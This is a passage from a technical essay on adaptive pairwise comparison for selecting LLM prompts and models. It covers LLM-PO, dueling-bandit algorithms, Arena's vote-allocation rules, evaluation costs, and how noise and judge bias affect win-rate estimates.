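2. Estimate each win probability by the proportion of wins so far, and find the policy whose worst estimated matchup is best.
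3. Put the estimates into the formula for the shares. If any pair has had fewer than c√t of the t comparisons so far, where c is a constant chosen beforehand, pick the pair with the fewest. Otherwise, pick the pair furthest behind its share.
4. Draw a new task, generate a response from each of the two policies, and record the judge's preference.
5. Calculate the evidence against the closest situation in which another policy would be best. Stop if it exceeds a threshold, and otherwise return to step 2.

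Suppose the shop has made 300 comparisons and c = 1.

| Pair | Comparisons | Wins for first prompt | Target | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B–A | 150 | 84 | 230 | 80 |
| B–C | 50 | 31 | 57 | 7 |
| B–D | 40 | 30 | 13 | none |
| A–C | 20 | 11 | 0 | none |
| A–D | 20 | 14 | 0 | none |
| C–D | 20 | 13 | 0 | none |

Every pair has had more than √300 ≈ 17 comparisons, so the procedure doesn't have to force any exploration. It picks B–A, the pair that is furthest behind. B has won 56% of its 150 comparisons with A. At that rate, each comparison adds 0.0072 to the evidence against A, for a total of 1.08. The evidence against the other two rivals is stronger. Voting continues because 1.08 is below the threshold, which is itself above ln(1/δ) ≈ 3.0.

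Forced exploration protects against bad luck early on. If D happened to win its first few comparisons with B, the estimated shares might send votes to other pairs for a long time, leaving the mistake uncorrected. The minimum ensures that every pair keeps receiving votes, so every estimate eventually settles on the true value.

### What the floor leaves out

Hu and colleagues prove that LLM-PO stays within the error level δ and that, as δ shrinks towards zero, its number of comparisons grows in proportion to the floor, with a constant factor that the theorem does not specify. The result on the number of comparisons describes the limit of very small δ, while the shop accepts 5%.

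The constant c, which sets the amount of forced exploration, can make a large practical difference. Twelve prompts form 66 pairs. If c = 1, as in Gharat and colleagues' closely related procedure, every pair must be compared at least √t times, which uses up the entire budget until t reaches 66² = 4,356. Until then, the procedure just rotates through all the pairs. With c = 0.1, this phase ends after 44 comparisons. The theorem holds for either constant, but with a budget of 3,000 votes, only c = 0.1 gives an adaptive experiment.

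Saad, Thuot and Verzelen (2026), in *The Sampling Complexity of Condorcet Winner Identification in Dueling Bandits*, analyse the comparisons needed to find strong opponents, which the floor omits. Suppose s of the K policies beat policy i by a margin of at least Δ. A procedure has to try about K/s opponents before it finds one that beats i by that margin, and it needs about 1/Δ² comparisons to assess each, so the search takes roughly K/(sΔ²) comparisons. Confirming the defeat then takes about ln(1/δ)/Δ² more. When δ is tiny, confirmation takes more comparisons than the search for most policies. At δ = 0.05, ln(1/δ) is only about 3, and with dozens of candidates the search can take more comparisons than confirmation.

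The search is unnecessary if the best policy is every other policy's strongest opponent, as in the four-prompt example, because comparing each candidate with the current leader is then enough. But Saad and colleagues consider this condition quite strong, and it can fail even when the policies can be ranked so that each one beats all those below it. For example, if B beats A with probability 0.55 and C with probability 0.60, and A beats C with probability 0.70, the ranking is B, A, C, but C's strongest opponent is A.

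Their procedure scores each remaining candidate on its result against a strong opponent and on its weaker results against the other candidates, then drops the lowest-scoring eighth and repeats. In simulations with 100 to 900 candidates, the number of comparisons it needed grew much more slowly than for an earlier method that searches for the strongest opponents and then verifies the result. They also show that the average number of comparisons can be a poor guide for setting a budget, because the number that a procedure stays within with probability 1 − δ can be up to K times the average.

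The floor counts comparisons as if they all cost the same. Gharat and colleagues extend it to models with different prices by choosing, for each inferior policy, the opponent that gives the most information per unit of cost. Suppose prompt B runs on a model that charges ten units a reply, while replies from the other three prompts cost one unit each. Comparing C with B gives 0.0201 of information for 11 units, or 0.0018 per unit. Comparing C with A gives 0.0050 for 2 units, or 0.0025 per unit. Ruling out C by comparing it with A takes four times as many comparisons but is still cheaper, provided the replies are the main expense. If the shop pays people to judge, their fee adds to the cost of every comparison, and B may again be the better opponent.

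### Policies that share features

Twelve policies built from three prompts, two guardrails and two temperatures have a lot in common. Hu and colleagues' second version of LLM-PO describes each policy by a list of features, xᵢ, and assumes that its Bradley–Terry score is a weighted sum of them:

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + e^(−θ·(xᵢ − xⱼ))).

The weights θ are the same for every policy, and there are only four here: two for the prompts (relative to the third), one for the guardrail and one for the temperature. Without the assumption, the shop would have to estimate 66 win probabilities.

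Six of the pairs differ only in the guardrail, and under this model all six measure the same number, so the shop can pool their votes. Forced exploration also has to cover fewer pairs, because four well-chosen ones are enough to determine the four weights.

The price is a harder calculation and a stronger assumption. The shares no longer have a simple formula. For each inferior policy, the procedure calculates

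(score gap to the best policy)² / (2 × variance of the estimated gap),

where the variance is what one comparison's worth of data would leave under a given set of shares. It then looks numerically for the shares that make the smallest of these ratios as large as possible. Several sets of shares may be equally good, so Hu and colleagues add a small, shrinking penalty that keeps the procedure from jumping between them. The formula also approximates the true floor by considering only alternatives close to reality, which makes the guarantee less exact than the one for unstructured policies.

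The assumption that a guardrail has the same effect on the score with every prompt could easily be false. A strict filter might do no harm to three-sentence answers but ruin step-by-step ones by cutting them off halfway. The pooled votes would then give a precise estimate of a uniform effect that doesn't exist, and the procedure could select the wrong policy with high confidence. The shop can add a feature for the combination of guardrail and prompt, but each added feature reduces the saving from pooling votes.

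The saving from choosing comparisons adaptively does not seem to come from the Bradley–Terry formula. *Active Ranking from Pairwise Comparisons and when Parametric Assumptions Don't Help* (Heckel, Shah and colleagues, 2016) studies adaptive procedures that rank items by average win rate. Its algorithm assumes nothing about the win probabilities. It compares each unplaced item with random opponents, keeps a confidence interval for the item's average win rate, and stops testing the item once the interval determines its place. The paper proves that even a procedure built on the Bradley–Terry formula, when that formula is exactly right, can improve on this algorithm by at most a logarithmic factor, as long as no win probability is close to 0 or 1.

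In their theorem, each item's score is a free parameter, so knowing one item's score reveals nothing about another's. In Hu and colleagues' version, the policies share weights, which reduces the number of unknowns. The theorem also describes how the number of comparisons needed grows, and it doesn't rule out reducing that number by a constant factor.

The condition on the win probabilities usually holds for language models, since even a large gap on Arena's leaderboard corresponds to a win probability well below 1. The result changes when win probabilities are close to 0 or 1, because ranking then becomes ordinary sorting. Sorting methods find the top item in about n log n comparisons, while Heckel and colleagues' algorithm needs about n² log n.

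They also tested what happens when the formula is slightly wrong. They started with ten items that followed Bradley–Terry exactly and replaced a growing fraction of the win probabilities with random numbers. Two algorithms designed for well-behaved preferences began picking the wrong winner far more often than their stated error level allowed. The assumption-free algorithm stayed accurate throughout.

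Applying the formula does make a non-adaptive plan more efficient. If the shop samples all six pairs of its four prompts equally and fits a free Bradley–Terry score to each prompt, it needs about 1,700 comparisons by Hu and colleagues' ratio instead of 3,200, because A's and B's results against C and D now count as evidence about A and B. Applying the formula to the adaptive plan lowers its total of 680 by only a few per cent, since no other comparison is more informative about A and B than a direct one. Against this fairer baseline, adaptive choice reduces the number of comparisons in the example by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 4.7.

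### Dueling bandits

Most of this theory comes from research on dueling bandits. Yisong Yue and Thorsten Joachims introduced the problem in 2009 for search engines, which can show a user results from two ranking methods and record which ones the user clicks. Bandit researchers call the options being compared "arms". *Preference-based Online Learning with Dueling Bandits* (2018) surveys the field's algorithms and the assumptions behind them.

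Researchers in this field often want to minimise regret. In *Relative Upper Confidence Bound for the K-Armed Dueling Bandit Problem*, Zoghi, Whiteson and colleagues (2013) define the regret of one comparison as the average margin by which the best arm beats the two arms shown. In the four-prompt example, showing a customer C and D gives a regret of (0.10 + 0.25)/2 = 0.175, and showing B and A gives 0.025. The regret is zero only when B, the best arm, is compared with itself.

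Their algorithm, RUCB, makes an optimistic estimate of each pair's win rate, as Zhou and colleagues did for each policy's test score. An arm stays in the pool of possible champions while its estimated win rate against every opponent is at least one half. RUCB picks a champion at random from this pool, then selects the opponent with the highest estimated win rate against it. After the vote, it updates the estimates and starts again.

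*Double Thompson Sampling for Dueling Bandits* (Wu and Liu, 2016) uses random draws instead. If A has beaten C six times and lost four times, the algorithm represents A's probability of beating C by a Beta(7, 5) distribution, which gives more weight to values that fit this record better. It draws one value for every pair, and its first candidate is the arm that beats the most others in these draws. It then makes a second, independent set of draws to find the opponent most likely to beat the first candidate. Draws for pairs with few votes vary widely, so the algorithm still sometimes chooses those pairs.

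Wu and Liu had to add confidence bounds to keep their algorithm from repeatedly choosing the wrong arm. Suppose arm 1 beats every other arm with probability 0.501, while arm 2 always beats every arm except arm 1. In most draws arm 2 beats more opponents than arm 1 does, so without the bounds the algorithm could keep choosing arm 2 for a long time. The bounds remove arm 2 once it has clearly lost to arm 1.

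Both algorithms eventually compare the winner with itself. This is acceptable in a search engine, because users then see the best results, but it is wasteful in an evaluation, because the outcome is random and provides no information. The algorithms therefore need some changes before they can be used to choose a policy, and Hu and colleagues adapted both to compare them with LLM-PO.

Others have applied Double Thompson Sampling directly to language models. *LLM Prompt Duel Optimizer* (2025) uses it to select prompts with a limited number of comparisons, then rewrites the best ones to create new candidates. Karlekar and colleagues use it to improve the answer to a single question. One model writes candidate answers, judges pairs of them and writes new ones based on the winners. The method drops any answer whose optimistic score is below the leader's pessimistic score. It reached 94% on MathBench,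 a set of multiple-choice mathematics questions, 20 percentage points above the strongest alternative. That result is for the whole loop, including writing new answers, so it does not show how much the choice of pairs contributed.

### Different goals need different rules

An allocation that is efficient for one purpose can be poor for another. The four prompts show how much the goal matters.

| Goal | What the votes must establish | Where they go |
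|---|---|---|
| Find the best prompt | Each other prompt loses to something | B–A 78%, B–C 19%, B–D 3%; at least 680 in all |
| Rank all four | The order of each neighbouring pair | B–A 48%, A–C 48%, C–D 4%; at least 1,100 in all |
| Know every win probability to within 5 points | A 95% margin for each pair | Between 14% and 18% for every pair; about 2,070 in all |
| Give customers good replies during the test | Which prompt to show | More and more to B against B |

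The figures for ranking come from the same argument as the floor for finding the best prompt, assuming the prompts have a consistent order. Any wrong ranking must reverse at least one pair of neighbours, so only the three neighbouring pairs need votes. A versus C gets no votes when the goal is to find the best prompt, but nearly half the votes when the goal is to rank all the prompts.

If the shop wants to estimate every win probability, it needs enough votes on every pair, because each pair's margin of error depends on its own number of votes. Under LLM-PO with c = 1, a pair that gets only the forced minimum has 100 votes after 10,000 comparisons, and its 95% margin is still about ±10 points. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) derives limits on how far an adaptive rule can concentrate its votes if the errors in the pairwise estimates are to shrink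 at the usual rate, in proportion to 1/√T after T comparisons.

A leaderboard meant to give equally precise Bradley–Terry scores for all its models needs different pairings again. A vote is most informative about a score when the chance of winning is about 50%, just as a test question is most informative when the chance of a correct answer is about 50%. For ruling a model out, the information is d(p, ½), which is highest when the match is lopsided. A new model should therefore be paired with opponents of similar strength if the goal is to score it for a leaderboard, but with the opponent most likely to beat it if the goal is to discard it.

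Regret changes the choice of opponent as well. Komiyama and colleagues' floor on regret contains the same d(p, ½), but they weigh it against the cost of showing users inferior options. The best opponent for ruling out arm i is the arm j with the smallest value of

(Δᵢ + Δⱼ) / (2 d(μ(i, j), ½)),

where Δ is the margin by which the best arm beats each of them. One of their examples uses data on six ranking methods from a real search engine. The fourth method lost to the second with probability 0.55 and to the best with 0.54. To identify the best method with the fewest comparisons, one would test the fourth against the second, which takes about a third fewer comparisons. To minimise regret, one would test it against the best, because every comparison with the second shows users two inferior rankings.

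The "best" policy can be defined in more than one way. Heckel and colleagues rank policies by average win rate, but the policy with the highest average may lose to another head to head, as arm 2 did in Wu and Liu's example. Zoghi and colleagues prefer the policy that beats every other, because users would choose it in a direct comparison. They add that finding the policy with the best average needs no special method. Comparing a policy with a random opponent gives a win or a loss whose expected value is the policy's average win rate, so any ordinary bandit algorithm will work. But the average depends on which opponents are included. If the shop adds five weak prompts that A beats more easily than B does, A's average can overtake B's even though customers' preferences between A and B haven't changed.

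### Close policies are expensive

No selection rule can make two nearly equal policies easy to separate. Suppose B beats A with probability 0.51 instead of 0.55. The information in one comparison falls from 0.0050 to 0.0002, and the minimum for the four prompts rises from about 680 comparisons to about 13,400, almost 99% of them on one pair. Equal sampling that uses only direct results would need about 79,500. The adaptive plan reduces the number of comparisons by a larger factor than before, but it is now far too expensive for most teams.

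As with fixed test sets, the saving in comparisons depends on how many rivals are close to the best policy. Suppose the best of twelve prompts has eleven rivals that are all equally close to it and indistinguishable from one another. An adaptive plan still has to examine all eleven pairs that include the best prompt and can skip only the other 55. This cuts the number of comparisons by a factor of six relative to sampling every pair equally and judging each by its direct results. With one close rival and ten much weaker ones, the factor approaches 66. Heckel and colleagues find no substantial gain in the first case when they measure average win rates, because every comparison then counts towards the averages of both policies.

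If two prompts tie exactly for first place, the lower bound on the number of votes is infinite. LLM-PO is designed to identify the single best policy and has no setting for a difference too small to matter. Simulation researchers have long used procedures that let the user specify such a difference and accept any design within that margin of the best. A team that would accept either of two prompts should set such a margin, or at least set a maximum number of votes before it starts.

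## How many comparisons adaptive selection saves in practice

Measured savings from adaptive selection range from about 5% to 80% of the comparisons. Some experiments look for one best policy, while others score every model on a leaderboard, and their baselines differ. A rule that needs 17% fewer votes than random pairing can show a much larger saving when measured against a plan that compares every pair on every prompt.

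### Finding one best policy

Hu and colleagues tested LLM-PO on 16 simulated policies, which form 120 pairs. They gave the policies almost evenly spaced Bradley–Terry scores, so that the best policy beats the second with probability 0.53 and the last with probability 0.87. They compared LLM-PO with adapted versions of RUCB and Double Thompson Sampling and with three simpler rules: rotating through all the pairs, drawing pairs at random, and ε-greedy, which usually compares the current leader with its strongest opponent and otherwise draws a random pair. They ran each rule 200 times with an error level of 5% and a cap of 30,000 comparisons.

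After a few thousand comparisons, LLM-PO picked the best policy almost every time. The versions of RUCB and Thompson sampling improved more slowly. The three simpler rules were much less accurate for the same number of comparisons, and none of them gathered enough evidence to stop before the cap.

The two non-adaptive rules had no realistic chance of stopping. By 30,000 comparisons, rotation had given each pair 250 votes. One vote between the top two policies provides 0.002 of evidence, so 250 votes provide about 0.5, but the stopping rule required almost 11. Rotation would have needed about 680,000 comparisons. Fitting Bradley–Terry scores to the same votes would reduce that to roughly 100,000, and dividing the votes among pairs in the ideal shares would reduce it to about 8,500. In this example, adaptive choice reduces the number of comparisons by a factor of about 12 relative to rotation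 with fitted scores and about 80 relative to plain rotation.

The ε-greedy rule also failed, even though it is adaptive. A likely reason is that it uses most of its votes on the leader's closest rival and samples the other 14 policies only occasionally, at random, although the procedure has to rule them out too.

These stopping times depend on a threshold that Hu and colleagues adopted because it works well in practice. Their theorem covers a stricter threshold, which is about 290 for 120 pairs if its unspecified constant is 1. Reaching it would take about 235,000 comparisons even with the ideal shares. The practical threshold kept errors well below 5% in the simulation, but a team that wants the proven guarantee cannot expect to stop after a few thousand votes.

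The second simulation had 32 policies described by six shared features, which gives 496 pairs. Every rule used the features to estimate the scores, so the rules differed mainly in how they chose pairs. LLM-PO stopped after 6,542 comparisons on average, 56% to 72% fewer than the other rules, which took roughly 15,000 to 23,000. This test is fairer than the first because the non-adaptive rules also pooled their votes. It is still favourable, since the simulated votes followed the assumed formula exactly.

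Hu and colleagues also ran four tasks on a real model, Llama-3 8B: counting objects, unscrambling words, finding a letter in the second word of a text, and adding numbers. They combined two system prompts with three reasoning strategies to make six policies. To establish the right answer, they compared each of the 15 pairs 300 times. They then allowed each rule 90 comparisons, or 60 for addition. LLM-PO was well ahead on counting objects and somewhat ahead on unscrambling words. It was perfect on the other two tasks, where its competitors did nearly as well.

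All four tasks have reference answers, and the judge was mostly a program that preferred the correct response and tossed a coin if both were wrong. Scoring each response against the reference answer would have worked here and avoided the coin tosses. Ninety comparisons use 180 responses, enough for all six policies to answer the same 30 questions. Hu and colleagues did not include direct scoring among their baselines, so their results support LLM-PO over other ways of choosing pairs but do not show whether pairwise comparison was worth using.

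In earlier research on text-generation tasks that lack a single right answer, Mohankumar and Khapra (2022), in *Active Evaluation*, ran 13 dueling-bandit algorithms on 13 datasets of human judgments. They found that choosing pairs adaptively could identify the top system with 80% fewer judgments than spreading them evenly over all pairs.

### Arena's selection rules

Leaderboards have to place every model, and the savings there are smaller. In its 2024 paper on Chatbot Arena, LMSYS described a rule that favours the pair whose confidence interval would shrink most with one more vote. The chance of choosing a pair is proportional to

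s/√n − s/√(n + 1),

where n is the number of votes the pair already has and s is the estimated standard deviation of one vote. For a pair with win probability p, s is roughly √(p(1 − p)), or 0.5 for an even contest and 0.3 for a contest that one side wins 90% of the time.

If two evenly matched pairs have 100 and 400 votes, the pair with 100 is about eight times as likely to come up next. With 100 votes each, a pair whose votes split 90–10 is 0.6 times as likely to come up as an even pair. The vote count therefore matters much more than how close the contest is, and any pair that falls behind in votes soon catches up. In the long run, a 90–10 pair still gets about 82% as many votes as an even one.

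LMSYS tested the rule by fitting Bradley–Terry scores to 213,576 real votes and then simulating new votes from those scores.

| Goal | Random pairs | Arena's 2024 rule | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win probabilities, to a precision of 0.2 | 6,800 votes | 4,400 votes | 35% |
| Bradley–Terry scores, to a precision of 0.3 | 17,200 votes | 16,400 votes | 5% |

Arena's leaderboard publishes scores, so the relevant saving is the 5% in the second row. The 35% saving may come more from spreading votes evenly across pairs than from learning from results. Fifty models form 1,225 pairs, and 6,800 random votes would leave a few pairs with a single vote and others with ten or more. Simply rotating through the pairs would also even out the votes, without using the results.

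Results from *UniCBE* (Yuan, Feng and colleagues, 2025) are consistent with this. Its method chooses both the prompt and the two models for each comparison by multiplying three weights. The first halves each time the two models have been compared or either has answered the prompt, the second is higher for pairs whose win rate is uncertain, and the third is higher for models with few comparisons. The experiments used 805 AlpacaEval instructions, GPT-4o as the judge and 15 models at a time, with results averaged over 10,000 runs. The method needed over 17% fewer comparisons than random choice to reach the same accuracy. Removing the first weight, which spreads comparisons evenly over pairs and prompts, reduced performance the most.

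The saving exceeded 50% in a second test, in which a new model joined after every 2,000 comparisons. Random choice keeps sending votes to models that already have plenty, whereas UniCBE gives the new model priority. This result is probably the more useful one for a leaderboard that adds models every week.

Yuan and colleagues also tested Arena's 2024 rule. It beat random choice with GPT-4o as the judge but had no advantage with GPT-3.5-turbo, whose preferences were noisier. AlpacaEval's own design did much worse than random pairing when no new models were being added. All its comparisons involve the same reference, so they give only indirect evidence about the other pairs.

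*Fewer Battles, More Gain* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) chooses pairs by Fisher information, a measure of how much a vote is expected to reduce uncertainty in the estimated scores. One version minimises the average variance of the scores, and the other minimises the volume of their joint confidence region, which accounts for correlations between their errors. On simulated and real data, both versions produced rankings more efficiently and reliably than existing ways of choosing pairs.

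Arena later moved towards a rule that favours highly ranked models. Sargent, Sun and colleagues describe a variant of it in *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (November 2026). Each model in the top 30% has a weight of 3 and every other model a weight of 1, and the probability of choosing a pair is proportional to the product of its two weights. A given pair of top models is therefore nine times as likely to be chosen as a given pair of lower ones. One reason for such a rule is that users enjoy the site more when they see good answers.

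When the list of models is long, each pair of top models still gets few extra votes. With 427 models, a pair of top models gets about 3.5 times the average number of votes per pair. If this rule had distributed all 9.2 million votes on Arena's text leaderboard, each pair of top models would have about 360. The real counts vary more between pairs because models join and leave.

### A rule aimed at first place

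Sargent and colleagues also tested a rule for finding the best of ten models. They used real prompts and responses but replaced the voters with a reward model (a model trained to score responses). The response with the higher score won, unless the scores were close, in which case the comparison counted as a tie. About 27.5% of comparisons were ties, roughly the same rate as on Arena.

After each vote, the targeted rule identifies the models that could still rank first. Nine times out of ten, it draws a pair that includes at least one of them, and otherwise it draws any pair at random. A trial succeeded if, after 10,000 votes, the confidence intervals showed that the right model ranked first and ruled out the other nine. Uniform sampling succeeded in 38% of 200 trials and the targeted rule in 52%. Both used inverse-probability weighting, which keeps the intervals valid when selection is adaptive.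 Adding a model judge's predictions to the targeted votes raised the success rate to 74%.

The improvement from 38% to 52% is too large to be chance over 200 trials, but it saves only a modest number of votes. If the outcome depends on one close rival, uniform sampling would need roughly 30% more votes to reach 52%. Two differences between the experiments help explain why LLM-PO's advantage over random pairs was much larger. Sargent and colleagues' baseline fits Bradley–Terry scores, so it already uses votes on other pairs. Their targeted rule is also less selective than LLM-PO's. If only two of the ten models could still be first, 17 pairs include at least one of them, and the rule divides most of its votes equally among all 17. The decisive pair would then get 5.5% of the votes, compared with 2.2% under uniform sampling and most of the votes under LLM-PO.

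A success rate of 52% also means that in almost half the trials, 10,000 votes were not enough to identify the best of ten models, even with a rule designed to find it.

### Choosing prompts, and knockout tournaments

An evaluator can also save judgments by choosing which prompts to judge. *Active Model Selection for Large Language Models* (Durmazkeser, Okanovic and colleagues, 2025) presents LLM Selector, a method for finding the model with the highest win rate against a single baseline model, using a pool of prompts that all the candidates have already answered. Before requesting a judgment, the method roughly predicts the result from how closely each response's wording resembles that of the other models' responses. It then sends the judge the prompt that is expected to most reduce the uncertainty about which model is best.

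Durmazkeser and colleagues tested LLM Selector on six benchmarks against five other ways of choosing prompts, including random choice. To find the best model in every run, LLM Selector needed 58% fewer judged prompts than the best competitor on Arena-Hard, 50% fewer on the medical set MediQA and 40% fewer on MT-Bench. On the other three benchmarks it needed about as many as the best competitor. To get within one percentage point of the best win rate, it needed almost 60% fewer judged prompts than the best competitor on Arena-Hard, but 7% more on AlpacaEval.

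These figures count prompts, and each judged prompt involves many comparisons. Arena-Hard had 68 models, so judging one prompt meant comparing 67 responses with the baseline's. The method also needs every model's response to every prompt before it starts, so it reduces the amount of judging but not the amount of generation.

Choosing prompts helps little when they are all about equally informative. Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, proves that when the differences between two models are spread thinly over many types of prompt, no way of dividing the votes does substantially better than sampling each type in proportion to how often it occurs. If a few types account for most of the difference, a small first round of votes can find them and a second can concentrate on them. Lee found that the differences were mostly spread thinly in Arena's votes but occasionally concentrated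 in a few types in MT-Bench.

Suppose the shop's two prompts differ only on refund requests. Collecting votes mainly on refunds would reveal the difference sooner, but the raw win rate would overrepresent refunds. The shop would have to reweight the results to match its normal mix of messages before it could say which prompt customers prefer overall.

*Arena-Lite* (Son, Oh and colleagues, 2024) uses a different adaptive plan. It holds one knockout tournament per prompt, with a random draw, and fits Bradley–Terry scores to all the matches. A tournament with n models takes n − 1 matches, whereas comparing each model with a fixed reference takes n. With 19 models and 500 prompts, that is 9,000 matches instead of 9,500, a reduction of 5%. Comparing all 171 pairs of models on every prompt would take 85,500 matches.

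The claim that the tournament's matches are more informative, because strong models meet each other repeatedly, has only weak support at the sizes tested. With GPT-4o as the judge and all 500 prompts, the tournament's ranking had a correlation of 0.970 with Chatbot Arena's, compared with 0.964 for the fixed reference. With 250 prompts, the fixed reference was slightly ahead, at 0.963 to 0.960. The tournament had a clearer advantage with the weaker judge GPT-4o-mini, at 0.933 to 0.912, but did worse than the fixed reference with the two smallest judges Son and colleagues tried.

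### What the comparisons cost

Fewer comparisons do not necessarily cost less. Suppose a team has 16 policies and 500 prompts, and each response costs $0.01 to generate. Grading a response costs $0.005 with a program or a cheap model and $0.50 with a person. Comparing two responses costs $0.01 with a model judge and $0.50 with a person. These prices are illustrative.

| Plan | Generating responses | Judging | Total |
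|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed set, automatic grading | 8,000 × $0.01 = $80 | 8,000 × $0.005 = $40 | $120 |
| Fixed set, human grading | 8,000 × $0.01 = $80 | 8,000 × $0.50 = $4,000 | $4,080 |
| 3,000 adaptive comparisons, human votes | 6,000 × $0.01 = $60 | 3,000 × $0.50 = $1,500 | $1,560 |
| 3,000 adaptive comparisons, model judge | 6,000 × $0.01 = $60 | 3,000 × $0.01 = $30 | $90 |

The adaptive plan costs less than half as much as the fixed set if people must judge both. If a program can grade the responses, human votes cost 13 times as much as the fixed set. Using a model judge lowers the cost of the adaptive plan to $90, but a $30 difference is unlikely to justify the work of setting up an adaptive experiment.

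Whether adaptive comparison is cheaper depends on how many comparisons the team needs. At these prices, adaptive human votes are cheaper than human grading of the fixed set up to about 7,800 comparisons, but cheaper than automatic grading only up to 230. A model judge is cheaper than automatic grading up to 4,000. In Hu and colleagues' simulation with 16 policies, LLM-PO chose correctly almost every time after a few thousand comparisons. Continuing until the stopping rule is met would take about 8,500 comparisons even with ideal shares. With human votes, that would cost $4,420, which is more than human grading of the fixed set.

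The plans also differ in the cost of adding a policy later. With the fixed set, adding a seventeenth policy costs $7.50 with automatic grading or $255 by hand. An adaptive experiment with a 5% error level needs at least 20 comparisons if the new policy loses to the current best 75% of the time, and at least 529 if it loses 55% of the time. With human votes, those minimums cost about $10 and $275. The adaptive plan is therefore very cheap for screening out bad policies but has no advantage for those close to the current best.

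Fifty cents is also low for a careful vote. When LMSYS asked graduate students to check the answers with a search engine before choosing, each comparison took three to five minutes. At $20 an hour, each vote costs $1.00 to $1.67. Careful grading of single responses would cost more too, so higher labour costs favour whichever plan needs fewer human decisions.

Grading only an adaptively chosen part of the fixed set may cost less than either plan. If this took the 5–15% of full resources that Zhou and colleagues usually needed, it would cost between $6 and $18 with automatic grading and between $204 and $612 with human grading, well below the pairwise plan with the same kind of judge. Most of the saving that people attribute to pairwise tournaments is available without pairs if a person or an automatic grader can score a single response reliably.

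Adaptive comparisons are cheaper than a fixed set only under fairly narrow conditions. The task must need human judgment, and the judges must be much better at comparing responses than at scoring them. The team must also want one winner and have few candidates close to it. The shop's choice between tones of voice for upset customers could meet all these conditions, but checking whether the replies state the correct returns period meets none of them.

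### Current leaders are too close

In the Arena votes that Lee analysed, most pairs of models were easy to tell apart. Among pairs with at least 200 decisive votes, the median margin corresponds to a win probability of 0.82, which takes 26 votes to detect with 90% power. One pair in ten had a win probability below 0.58 and needed about 400 votes or more.

The models at the top of the leaderboard are now much closer than that. Claude Fable 5's two-point lead in September 2026 implies that votes would split 503 to 497. With that split, a 95% confidence interval would exclude a tie only after about 116,000 direct votes. A 90% chance of detecting the difference would require about 317,000 votes by Lee's formula, which divides 2.63 by the square of the margin.

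Adaptive selection cannot reduce these numbers much, because the votes are needed to tell the close pair apart. Even a procedure that stops as soon as the evidence is strong enough needs at least 160,000 direct votes on average at a 5% error level.

A platform with Arena's traffic could collect 317,000 votes for one pair, since that is about 3% of the votes on its text leaderboard, but it could not do so for every close pair. In October 2026, according to Sargent and colleagues, the top model on Arena's mathematics leaderboard had possible ranks from 1 to 29, and the top five models had an average of 27 possible ranks each.

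A company that pays its voters $0.52 a comparison would spend about $60,000 on 116,000 votes, and the winner would be a model that users prefer 50.3% of the time.

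## Noise and bias in human and model votes

The vote counts so far assume that the average vote is right. A single vote can go wrong because of an odd prompt, an unlucky reply or an unusual judge, but such errors cancel out as votes accumulate. They are noise. A bias pushes votes the same way every time. For example, a judge who likes long replies will keep favouring whichever policy writes more. After n independent votes, the expected squared error of a measured win rate is

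bias² + (variance of one vote)/n.

More votes shrink only the second term.

### A new prompt or a second vote

A vote between two policies of similar strength has a variance of about 0.25, which has three parts. V_P is the variation in win probability from one prompt to another. V_R is the variation between pairs of replies to the same prompt, since each policy could have answered differently. V_J is the disagreement between judges who read the same two replies. If the shop uses n prompts, generates r pairs of replies to each and shows every pair to k judges, the variance of its measured win rate is

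V_P/n + V_R/(nr) + V_J/(nrk).

The total number of votes is N = nrk, so the same expression equals

(rk × V_P + k × V_R + V_J)/N.

For a fixed N, this is smallest when r and k are both 1, so that every vote uses a new prompt. A second vote on the same replies averages out only the judges' disagreement, while a vote on a new prompt averages out all three parts. Suppose the parts are 0.05, 0.08 and 0.12.

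| How the shop uses 1,000 votes | Standard error |
|---|---|
| 1,000 messages, one vote each | 1.6 points |
| 500 messages, two fresh pairs of replies each, one vote per pair | 1.7 points |
| 500 messages, one pair of replies each, two votes per pair | 1.9 points |

The last plan would need 1,520 votes to match the first.

Experiments mostly support this. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) compares studies with the same annotation budget and finds that rating n documents once each consistently gives more stable rankings than rating half as many twice. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) reports an apparent exception, in which up to 100 ratings per item made results more reproducible than fewer ratings of more items. The formula above applies to a plain average of votes, but some other measures, such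 as accuracy against the majority's label, depend on first establishing what raters think of each item, so repeated ratings can be worth their cost.

Costs could also affect whether to collect a second vote on the same pair of replies, because a new message needs two new replies. At the illustrative prices used earlier, two replies cost $0.02 and a human vote $0.50, so using a new message adds only 4% to the cost of the vote. With a model judge at $0.01 a comparison, one and two votes per pair are about equally efficient in this example. But a model judge at zero temperature tends to repeat its first answer, in which case the second vote adds no information.

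How much of the noise comes from the questions and how much from the sampled answers depends on the policies. When Wang used SWE-bench Verified to compare two training runs that started from the same checkpoint, the standard error from the questions was about a sixth of that from the sampled answers. The shop's prompts share a base model, so they may behave similarly. If they do, fresh replies to an old message would be nearly as useful as a new message.

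Randomness in sampling models' answers can be enough to reorder a leaderboard. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Anytime-Valid LLM Leaderboards via Benchmark-weighted and Block-Factorized e-Processes*, ran ten models 20 times on the same GSM8K questions. In nine of the 20 runs, the ranking differed from the ranking based on all 20 combined. Three closely matched models accounted for every reversal.

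The formula also ignores judges' lasting tastes. Suppose ten employees cast 100 votes each, and their personal win rates for prompt B have a standard deviation of 10 points. The standard error is then 3.5 points instead of 1.6, and more votes from the same ten people cannot bring it below 3.2, so the shop would have to recruit more judges. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) shows the effect on real ratings. When its analysis tracks each rater across items, the best number of raters per item rises from 40 to 100 on one safety dataset.

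*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) separates random components of error, which shrink with more data, from the effects of design choices such as the model, the temperature and the scoring method. These effects, including that of relying on a single model judge, shrink only if the evaluator repeats the study with different choices.

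### A small bias on a close pair

Suppose customers would prefer B to A 52% of the time, but the judges are biased against B by three percentage points. B's share of the votes then approaches 49% as votes accumulate.

| Votes | Typical 95% interval for B's win rate | Chance that A is ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 39% to 59% | 58% |
| 1,000 | 46% to 52% | 74% |
| 10,000 | 48.0% to 50.0% | 98% |
| 100,000 | 48.7% to 49.3% | almost 100% |

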